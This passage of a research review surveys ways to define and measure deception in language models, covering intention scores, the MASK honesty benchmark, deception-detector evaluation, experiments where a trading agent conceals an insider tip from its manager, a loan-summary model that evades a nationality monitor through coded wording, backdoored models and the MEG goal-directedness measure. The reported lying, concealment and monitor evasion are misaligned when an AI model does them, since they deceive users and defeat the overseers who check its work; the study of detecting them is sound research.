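*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) mentions Ward and colleagues only as researchers who prompted models to deceive. The paper builds a separate formalism from a definition in psychology: deception is a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the deceiver considers false.

Their test gives a model a list of which people can contact which others, and asks whether one person can reach another. In some questions the chain of contacts is complete, and in others a link is missing. A model that only wants to be right should do equally well on both kinds, so they define a score for deceptive intention:

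intention score = log [P(correct | complete chain) / P(correct | broken chain)]

Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of complete chains and 60 per cent of broken ones. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. Because the model may simply favour the word "yes", Wu and colleagues also ask every question in reverse, so that the correct answer for a complete chain is "no". If the model is then right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds, the reversed ratio is 1. The final score is the natural logarithm of the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1.5 × 1), which is about 0.20, so half of the original 0.41 in this example came from favouring "yes".

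The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a hard question wrong but answers a simpler, related question correctly in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the simpler question as the model's belief and the answer to the hard one as what it chose to express. They tested 16 models, and for most of them both scores rose together as the questions got harder. They admit that neither score is enough by itself, because uneven accuracy may reflect a systematic mistake and inconsistency may reflect guessing on hard questions. They regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

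But both scores could rise without the model trying to make anyone believe anything. A model that loses track of long chains, and then assumes that the people are connected, will do badly on long broken chains and recover when the question is short. Shkolnikov (2026) makes a similar objection in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, and adds that the test doesn't show how the model would benefit from misleading the user. The simpler question is also new input, so the model's answer shows what it favours after reading that question, which may differ from what it believed earlier.

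### Measuring the listener's beliefs

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask which measure of deception best matches human judgement. They generated conversations between language models, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 of the conversations were.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
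|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of statements that a judging model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deception rating | The judging model's average rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements that the judging model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move per statement | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up, per statement | 0.788 |

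Abdulhai and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues as a source for the falsehood count. This is an odd match, because under the formal definition someone can deceive with true statements, and can sincerely say something false without deceiving.

Belief misalignment and deceptive regret, the two measures that track the listener's beliefs, matched human ratings best. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer initially gives a probability of 0.5 to its being spacious and 0.5 to its having a garage. The buyer's beliefs are then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 away from the truth. The seller makes two statements, one of which raises the buyer's probability that the house is spacious to 0.9. The distance is now 1.4, so belief misalignment is (1.4 − 1) / 2 = 0.2. If an honest seller had lowered that probability to 0.1 instead, the distance would be 0.6 and belief misalignment would be −0.2. Deceptive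 regret is 0.2 in both cases because it ignores the direction of the change.

Belief misalignment takes no account of what the speaker knew or wanted, but it has been useful. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model to reduce it in the house conversations. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the developer's standard instruction-tuned version, but it also did worse at the task, with a reward of 0.40 against 0.53. The match with human ratings does not show how people would rate an honest mistake, because the seller's instructions always listed the true features of the house.

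### One answer under four definitions

These definitions differ on an example from Wu and colleagues. Asked three times which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, a model correctly answers "Intel" each time. When the user adds that they have always been loyal to AMD, the model answers "AMD" each time, which Wu and colleagues call deception.

Park and colleagues would agree, because this is sycophancy, and training for approval could explain it. Apollo Research would not call it strategic without evidence that the model flatters users to further some goal. Researchers could look for such evidence by telling the model that the user will not rate its answer. If the model says "AMD" to loyal AMD users in 90 out of 100 conversations when they can rate it, and in 88 when they cannot, the flattery looks like a habit. A drop from 90 to 15 would suggest a strategy for getting good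 ratings. Park and colleagues would classify the behavior the same way in both cases.

The table adds two further variants. In the formal definition, the user's decision is what rating to give.

| What the model does | Park and colleagues | Apollo Research | Chen and colleagues | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "AMD" to AMD users out of a habit that it learned from ratings | Deceptive | Not strategic | Deceptive, if ratings benefit the model | Not deceptive: clause 1 fails |
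| Says "AMD" to AMD users in order to get a high rating | Deceptive | Strategic | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Sincerely says "AMD" to everyone, copying an error in its training text | Deceptive | Not strategic | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: clause 3 fails |
| Wrongly believes the answer is AMD, but says "Intel" to please an Intel user | Not deceptive | Strategic, as an attempt | Deceptive | Not deceptive: clause 2 fails |

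The last row is odd for Chen and colleagues because their summary presents deception as causing false beliefs, but the user in that row ends up with a true belief.

### Should a definition require intention?

The main argument for leaving intention out of a definition of deception is that the harm does not depend on it. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a chatbot tends to agree with users is no better off than one whom a chatbot misled on purpose. A comment on the forum version of *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* applies this to oversight, using the examples of a robot hand that learned to fool the people giving it feedback and simulated organisms that evolved to behave differently during evaluation. Both systems defeated the checks on them without needing to be aware of any strategy.

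The other argument is that nobody can observe a language model's intentions. This is true, but experiments can test for some of what intention involves. Shkolnikov adapted an experiment in which an AI stock trader acts on an insider tip and then has to report to its manager, Amy. In some prompts Amy already knew about the tip, and in others she did not. If the model conceals the tip to mislead Amy, it should conceal it less often when she already knows.

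Shkolnikov measured how strongly two open models, Gemma and Qwen, favoured the concealing answer, with the same payoff in both conditions. Amy's ignorance of the tip strengthened Gemma's preference for concealment by 33 percentage points and Qwen's by 13. The effect depended heavily on wording, with differences of 59 and 25 points when the honest answer was "yes", but 8 points and 1 point when it was "no". So one can test whether a model's answer depends on the chance to mislead, but a single question would give a poor estimate of how much.

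Those who want to keep intention, or something like it, argue that without it a definition lumps together error, sycophancy and plotting. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and training for hallucination, but adversarial testing and governance for deception. Shkolnikov gives the extreme example of a system that tosses two fair coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit or conceal the trade. A quarter of the time, by chance, it announces that it will trade and conceal it, which looks like a plan to deceive.

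Park and colleagues could reply that coin tosses are not a systematic pattern in pursuit of an outcome. The coin-toss example works better against researchers who count deception in individual transcripts, because language models choose their words partly at random, and a model can give a false answer even when it assigned the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a model misled someone.

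Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, adds that the most skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from outside. A behavioural definition also gives researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Work by DeLeeuw and colleagues is consistent with this criticism. They searched two models for internal features that an automatic process had labelled as related to deception. In one model, most of these features stayed inactive while it lied. In the other, adjusting more than 100 of them did not stop it from lying. The labels may have been wrong, but the definition offered no help in choosing better ones.

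Researchers who adopt a behavioural definition of deception often bring mental terms such as belief and intent back when they apply it. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Park and colleagues, but the model that labels responses must find evidence of an attempt to mislead and must not count ordinary errors. The paper's best detection method asked models how likely their own answers were to be true and treated low reported belief as a sign of deception. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, this method scored up to 0.99 when researchers had told the model to give false answers and up to 0.89 when they had not. It worked less well on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, because these models rated their false answers as likely to be true.

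Strawson's charge of changing the subject can apply to either side, depending on the question. Someone who asks whether a chatbot is lying to them wants to know more than whether its users end up with false beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues report that language models behave deceptively in about 26 per cent of turns without any instruction to deceive, and many readers will picture something more deliberate than the study measured. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on a chatbot learns little from hearing that it never deceives intentionally, because it could still mislead patients every day. Carnap would allow an exact concept for each question. Calling both "deception" causes confusion, which is a good reason to use "functional deception" for causing false beliefs, whatever the intent, and "strategic deception" for doing so intentionally.

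### How far the formal definition has spread

| Work | What it takes from the formal definition | Level of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | An example of prompting models to deceive | Cited |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | A source for counting falsehoods | Cited |
| Summerfield and colleagues | An example of careful definition, restated loosely | Paraphrased |
| Taylor and Bergen | A working notion of deception, without intention | Paraphrased |
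| DeLeeuw and colleagues | A summary, before they choose another definition | Paraphrased |
| Apollo Research | The one-sentence version, with two changes | Paraphrased |

Apollo Research comes closest to building on the definition, but it reworked the English sentence, not the mathematics. Its version has had some influence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) cite it along with the other two when they define strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

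The clearest use of the formal definition as a measurement is still the 2023 work on two small games by Sahbane and colleagues, including Ward. Since mid-2025, nobody appears to have published a computation of all three clauses for a language model. Shkolnikov tests something close to the first clause in the experiment with Amy, but does not cite the definition. Research papers cannot show whether the definition has affected a safety decision. Evidence would have to come from companies' safety frameworks or the system cards they publish with new models.

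## Whether language models have the beliefs and intentions the definition needs

Two of the three clauses in the formal definition of deception concern the deceiver's mind. S must intend to cause T's decision and must not believe the proposition. Researchers who chose behavioural definitions hoped to avoid claims about what language models intend or believe. Work on detecting deception has made such claims necessary again, because researchers can only check a detector if they have examples in which they are confident that a model was deceiving someone and others in which they are confident that it was honest.

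Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, argue in their paper on deception detectors that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that this is the main obstacle to progress. A detector might, for example, read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and raise an alarm when the model is trying to mislead. To measure how often the alarm is right, researchers have to label transcripts as deceptive or honest. But the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story, so each label is also a claim about what the model believed and wanted.

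The argument covers only strategic deception because developers have other tools for other kinds. A developer can measure flattery by reading what a chatbot says and then train it away. A model that deceives strategically and can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during the tests.

### Reflex or strategy

To separate strategic deception from simpler kinds, Smith and colleagues adapt levels that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. At the lowest level, a stick insect deceives predators passively, since it can't stop looking like a twig. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A bluffing poker player's deception is strategic, unlike the other two, because the player acts to affect the opponent's beliefs and would bet differently if the opponent seemed likely to call. Mitchell and Thompson also separated instincts from learned habits, but Smith and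 colleagues merge these into "conditioned" deception because a language model's training has no obvious equivalent of that distinction.

A stick insect's disguise clearly involves no intent to deceive, but intent is much harder to judge in a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

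The same doubt arises about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model approved or rejected each applicant based on the summary. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this concealment, or it may have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about certain people without representing why. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say somebody would have to investigate.

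### Lying measured against a model's own beliefs

The best-known attempt to include belief in a test of honesty is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed honesty tests measure only accuracy, so a model seems to become more honest as it learns more facts. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true.

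MASK has about 1,500 examples, each based on a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. MASK also uses neutral prompts to ask the model about the proposition directly three times, and adds two indirect prompts for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the model's belief. A second model extracts what each answer says about the proposition, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

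The honesty score is one minus the share of examples in which the model lies. Evasive answers and cases in which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies. A model that lies in 30 examples out of 100, gives evasive answers in 50 and is honest in 20 therefore scores 70 per cent. Among the models in the main table, all from early 2025 or earlier, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, so the benchmark separates honesty from knowledge.

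The benchmark measures belief but not intention. Ren and colleagues say that the intent to mislead is "built into the fabric of the examples" and that they do not check for it. They checked their labels in two ways. On a set of 150 examples, the automatic procedure agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether what it had said was true, and its answers matched the labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. The second check does not rule out role-play, because a model playing a role would also say afterwards that its statements were false.

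Other researchers have used MASK as a ready-made measurement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses it in work on making models more honest by adjusting their activations. According to Smith and colleagues, Rowan Wang and co-authors used it to evaluate methods of detecting deception, and xAI, the developer of Grok, uses it in its draft risk management framework. MASK has therefore come closer to safety decisions than the formal definition has, although its inclusion in a framework does not show that a score has ever changed a decision.

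### Is role-play deception?

Smith and colleagues object to the labels mainly because the models may be acting. In one MASK example, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction, and a writer doesn't deceive anyone by inventing a character who lies.

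To test this, they asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such system prompts in ordinary use. All except the small Gemma model judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher" or something similar for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. They admit that asking about realism may itself make a model judge prompts less realistic, so the results don't show how Gemini interpreted the scenario while answering it. Ren and colleagues had tried to leave out obvious role-play, so the problem seems hard to avoid even for people looking for it.

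In another test, from an early version of a different dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that gives the wrong letter seems to be deceiving the user. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it. Gemma may have wanted to refuse but, having been told to reply with one letter, given a wrong one as a compromise. Or it may have wanted to deceive the user but been too weak a model to hide it.

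MASK's labels can also miss lies, because the benchmark checks only a single proposition. In an example about a church with rodents, the model admits that the staff know about them, which is the only proposition MASK checks, but then invents a pest control company and claims that the rodents stay away from the sanctuary. MASK counts this as honest. When a model judged whole transcripts instead of single propositions, it often found lies in ones that MASK had passed. Smith and colleagues accept that such errors matter less for the benchmark's original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, since similar errors affect all of them. The errors matter a great deal to someone who needs each individual label to be right.

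Existing lie detectors also often fail when models role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight detectors they tested failed to pick out the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. It isn't obvious what a good detector should do here, because the conspiracy theorist believes what he says, but the model playing him may know it is false.

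### Prompts that change what a model believes

MASK takes a belief from one conversation and assumes the model still holds it in another. Smith and colleagues think this assumption can fail. They told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie about its identity. But it kept saying so when they told it to stop role-playing. It called itself Gemini again only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

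When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, a simple request to stop was enough to end the role-play, as it almost always was in MASK scenarios. So Gemini apparently took the earlier prompt as information and this one as a request to role-play, which would make its false statement under the earlier prompt sincere. Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was just following its system prompt faithfully, but that would not explain why it dropped the pretence so easily in the other cases.

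### Why the workarounds fall short

One proposal is to look for statements that a model knows to be false, regardless of its intentions. This still requires knowing what the model believes. If training makes a model answer wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears, the model may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Fiction is also a problem, because a model can write statements it knows to be false without deceiving anyone.

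A lie detector can also miss deception that involves no false statements. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three openly available models and found that some reliably deceived with misleading statements that were not false. Follow-up questions would help detect some of these cases. In one example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend, and she avoids the question by saying truthfully that he has been ill. If John pressed her for a yes or no, she would have to lie or admit that she has seen him.

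Another proposal is to label deception using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can easily label it deceptive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which still need to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception. But a model that deceives without writing down its intention would be labeled "honest". Researchers could then end up with a detector that only catches deception when a model states its intention, and have no way to find out.

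A third approach is to train a model to lie, so that its designers know when it is lying. This training directly shapes what the model does, but it may not give the model the belief its designers intended. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

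The researchers then trained 13 models of their own and used each model's written reasoning to check what it believed. One model believes that its user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine *allée* and explains why in its reasoning. On tasks where gender mattered, one version of this type of model acted on the belief in 60 per cent of cases, and a newer version did so in 78 per cent. This is better evidence of belief than a repeated phrase would be, because nobody had trained the models on those tasks.

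Three detectors that rely on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the belief showed in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. They describe the underlying difficulty as circular because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they already know how to catch.

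Smith and colleagues discuss two other options. Researchers could study deception that arises on its own when models write software or use tools, where a model's actions can contradict its statements. Such cases are more realistic, but they have more possible explanations. Researchers could also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody could show that it did without examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want that evidence before halting a release because the detector raised an alarm.

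### Do language models have beliefs at all?

All this assumes that language models have beliefs that a label could describe correctly or incorrectly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods of reading beliefs from activations, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. In the journal version, they also rejected several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treated the question as empirical.

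*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four conditions for calling a representation inside a model a belief. The representation should be accurate about matters the model knows, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its answers. No single condition is enough. For example, a representation that tracked the content of encyclopedias would be accurate and fairly coherent, but it would not be the model's belief if the model didn't use it to produce answers.

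Smith and colleagues require less than this. They follow Dennett in holding that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict the model's behavior, whether or not researchers can find it in the activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested almost exactly this idea. They inferred a single number from a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's answers to new prompts. It predicted them well enough that Smolin and Wilder concluded that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. Ren and colleagues had likewise found that larger models answer related questions more consistently.

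These results make it hard to argue that it is always a mistake to talk about language models having beliefs. But they don't settle what a model believes in a particular conversation when it has a reason to mislead, which is what a label requires. Smith and colleagues explain why this is much harder than with animals. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of meat, we conclude that it doesn't know about the meat, because we know that it wants food. Any two of belief, desire and action help us infer the third. With a language model, the desires are uncertain as well. A wrong answer may come from a false belief and a wish to help, or from a true belief and a wish to mislead. And in conversation a model's only actions are more statements, so nobody can check what it says against what it does.

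### Four ways to misread an experiment

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, varied the possible causes of deceptive behaviour one at a time. He used the example of two coins that sometimes announce a concealed crime to show that an output can look deceptive without coming from a deceptive process. He then built on this example to identify four mistaken inferences.

| Error | What the researcher observes | What the researcher wrongly concludes |
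|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice | It had made that choice before anyone asked |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | It preferred the false answer to the true one |
| Utility misattribution | The model prefers a false answer | It does so because of what it gains by misleading someone |
| Emergence misattribution | The model deceives to gain something | It came up with the goal or the strategy itself |

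He tested them on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, he told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point the text was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices in different runs. When he later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten options. Another team had seen answers drift in a similar game and inferred that the model's belief was changing, but in this game the model held no belief that could change.

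When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the drift almost disappeared. So the models can stick to a secret choice once it is written in their text. The drift finding would not apply to a model that writes private notes before replying "DONE", because it could write its choice there.

In another experiment the models read a twenty-line equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and a separate rule then picks one, partly at random. Some rules discard unlikely words. When the rule allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false, even in cases where the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Shkolnikov also let a random device choose between the two answers. It picked the false one about 53 per cent of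 the time, and the resulting transcripts looked the same as a liar's.

In the stock-trading experiment, the models played a trading system called Alpha. They preferred more strongly to conceal the insider tip when their manager, Amy, did not already know about it. A follow-up test of whether the change in Amy's beliefs caused this difference was inconclusive.

Shkolnikov then gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. A model pursuing that objective should conceal the tip when concealment protects the gains and admit it when concealment would forfeit them. Under positively worded questions, the objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 when it would forfeit them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points. The objective therefore had a smaller effect when concealment would forfeit the gains, but it still increased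 the preference for concealment. Shkolnikov concludes that the behaviour does not follow the stated objective, but he treats the comparison as exploratory because the models had done poorly on questions checking that they understood the payoffs. They may have misread the rules rather than ignored the objective.

The last experiment compared a prompt that gave Alpha a goal and a motive to hide the tip with one that also told it how. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it revealed the answer, the increases were about 36 and 29 points. An experiment whose prompt contains the tactic is therefore weak evidence that a model would have thought of it on its own. The result doesn't show that models can't devise deceptive tactics, and stronger models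 may need less help.

None of the 15 works in Shkolnikov's reference list is by the Causal Incentives Working Group. He seems to have arrived at causal tests separately, by asking what would distinguish a liar from a pair of coins. The choice of similar tests by people with different starting points is some evidence that the tests capture something important about deception, but not that the formal definition persuaded anyone.

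### Applying the three clauses to these cases

Nobody has published an analysis of these cases under the formal definition, so the reasoning from here on is this report's own. It applies the definition's tests, under which S believes a proposition only if S's behaviour depends on it, and intends an outcome only if S's behaviour depends on whether that outcome is already certain.

When Gemini is told that it is Qwen, it acts accordingly, and it changes its answer when it gets convincing evidence to the contrary. By the belief test it believes that it is Qwen, so clause 3 fails and it is not deceiving anyone. When Gemini is told to pretend, it calls itself Qwen although the prompt has made clear that it isn't. Its answer doesn't depend on whether it is Qwen, so it does not believe what it says, and clause 3 holds. The definition therefore leads to the same conclusions as Smith and colleagues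 reached about both prompts, and gives a reason for them.

The definition works less well for the White House scene, because someone first has to decide who T is. If T is the President, the agent lies to stop him from acting, he believes the lie, and all three clauses can hold. If T is the researcher who wrote the prompt, clause 2 fails, because the researcher knows that the documents, the breach and the President are invented. Ward and colleagues hold that intention depends on the agent's causal model of its situation, so the right choice of T depends on whether Gemini's model contains a President or only a reader. The definition makes that question precise but doesn't answer it, and Smith and colleagues were unable to find out.

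In the trading experiment, the intention test compares what Alpha does with and without a guarantee that the trade will stand. If Alpha conceals the tip to keep compliance staff from reversing the trade, the guarantee should remove its reason for concealment. Shkolnikov included a condition in which the report could not affect the trade. This has to be compared with the condition in which admitting the tip forfeits the gains, but that is one of the conditions where the models did poorly on questions about the payoffs. Changing what Amy knows is a different intervention because it doesn't make her decision certain. It does show that the model's preference depends on whether there is anyone left to mislead, which is close to what clause 1 is meant to capture.

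A language model's probabilities also shift a little with almost any change in wording. If every shift counts as a new policy, a model intends nearly everything. Ward and colleagues avoid this by counting only changes in the meaning of the answer. Shkolnikov treats differences within 5 points as negligible when testing whether two conditions are equivalent. By that standard, what Amy knows shifts Gemma's probabilities enough to count whether the honest answer is "yes" or "no", but shifts Qwen's enough only when it is "yes". The definition does not include such a threshold, so whoever applies it to a language model has to choose one.

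Can these tests distinguish a habit learned in training from planning at the time of acting? In the example of the model that summarises loan applications, T is the monitor, which decides whether to penalise a summary. The intention test guarantees that the monitor will not penalise any summary, and checks whether the model would still write in code. The test's result depends on when the intervention happens.

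| System | Outcome made certain | Would it change if the intervention came after training or evolution? | Would it have changed if the intervention had come before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick insect | Predators leave it alone | No | Yes, its ancestors would have had no reason to resemble twigs |
| Loan model with one fixed habit | The monitor never penalises | No | Yes, it could have learned to name nationalities openly |
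| Loan model that plans | The monitor never penalises | Yes | Yes |
| Loan model with a separate habit for each notice about the monitor | The monitor never penalises | Yes, if the notice resembles one from training | Yes |

If the intervention comes before training, all four systems pass, so the test cannot distinguish an insect from a system that plans. This is the thermostat problem again, because the process that produced the behaviour adapts even if the resulting system does not. If the intervention comes after training, the test distinguishes a single fixed habit from planning. Ward and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4 intervene after training, changing the prompt but not the weights. In one, a user who fears a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 says only to call for help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues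 take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

But a model that had read thousands of medical conversations might have learned both replies as habits, one for each kind of message. Like the last system in the table, it would pass the test without planning. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent responds optimally to every possible intervention and changes its policy only when doing so brings a strict gain. A model relying on a finite set of habits would fail to meet this condition for some interventions, but almost certainly so would every existing language model.

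For someone who follows Dennett, this may not matter, since a large enough set of habits is predictable in the same way as a plan. It matters for safety in situations unlike any in training, where habits would no longer produce deception but a planner would keep deceiving. An experimenter can partly tell the two apart by testing in such situations, for example by telling the loan model in some unfamiliar way that the monitor is gone. If the model then starts naming nationalities, a reflex is a much less likely explanation. If it doesn't, it may have only a reflex, or it may not have believed the message.

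## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: the measure and the objections to it

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The result is a number, whereas the group's tests for agency, belief and intention give yes-or-no answers. MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG at NeurIPS in 2024 as an exact version of Dennett's intentional stance.

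### From a goal to a prediction

Measuring how well a desire for cheese predicts a mouse's behaviour requires first specifying what behaviour that desire predicts. If it predicted that the mouse always gets the cheese, a single failure would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could achieve and, for each level, take the most random policy that achieves it, using entropy, the standard measure of randomness. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random model that fits the known facts because it adds the fewest assumptions.

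Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and two mice each get it 80 per cent of the time. The first mouse goes to the correct side 80 per cent of the time, wherever the cheese is. The second always finds cheese on the right but finds it on the left only 60 per cent of the time. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why the second mouse favours the right. The first mouse's policy has higher entropy (0.50, against 0.34 for the second), so it represents a cheese-seeker with this level of success.

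The next step is to find which of these most random policies best predicts what the system does. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the action the system took, so 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. Subtracting the score of a random guess gives the measure:

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, m is one of the most random policies, D is a decision, and n is the number of options at that decision. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over the behaviour that π produces.

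For the first mouse, the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, this prediction scores

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Predicting by coin toss scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
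|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.69 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 60 per cent | 0.02 |
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

One can read these scores as amounts of evidence. Each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than moving at random, because e^0.69 is about 2. For the 80 per cent mouse, each run typically multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so ten runs multiply them by about 7.

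A mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because it would be very unlikely to avoid the cheese so reliably by accident. To separate the two, MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that computes this for Markov decision processes without searching through all the policies. In these tasks, a system makes a series of decisions and sees the current state before each one. For a single decision, the most random policies all choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The rationality parameter β is 0 for a coin toss and grows as the policy gets better at reaching the goal. With utilities of +1 and −1, setting β to log 2 gives odds of 2 to ½, or 4 to 1, which matches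 the 80 per cent mouse.

The algorithm finds the best β by comparing the model's average utility with the mouse's. At β = 0 the model averages 0 and the mouse averages 0.6, so the algorithm raises β until the averages match. For a known goal, a system's score therefore depends only on its average utility. The mouse that favours the right also averages 0.6, so it also scores 0.19.

### Three properties that MacDermott and colleagues proved

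Multiplying all the utilities by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, does not change MEG. Shimi's "focus" lacked this property, and so does the obvious adaptation of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a goal from behaviour. Putting a utility function directly into that technique's formula gives the prediction for a perfect mouse a score of −0.13 when cheese is worth +1 and its absence −1, but −0.018 when both values are doubled. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the units had changed. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the utilities double.

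They also proved that MEG always lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy that acts completely at random scores 0. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the unique best or unique worst policy for the goal. For ten decisions with four options each, the maximum is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. MacDermott and colleagues think it makes sense for larger tasks to have a larger range, because they give an observer more chances to see evidence of a goal, but this means scores from tasks of different sizes can't be compared directly.

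Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. In that case every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, which predicts the system's actions no better than chance.

### When nobody knows the goal

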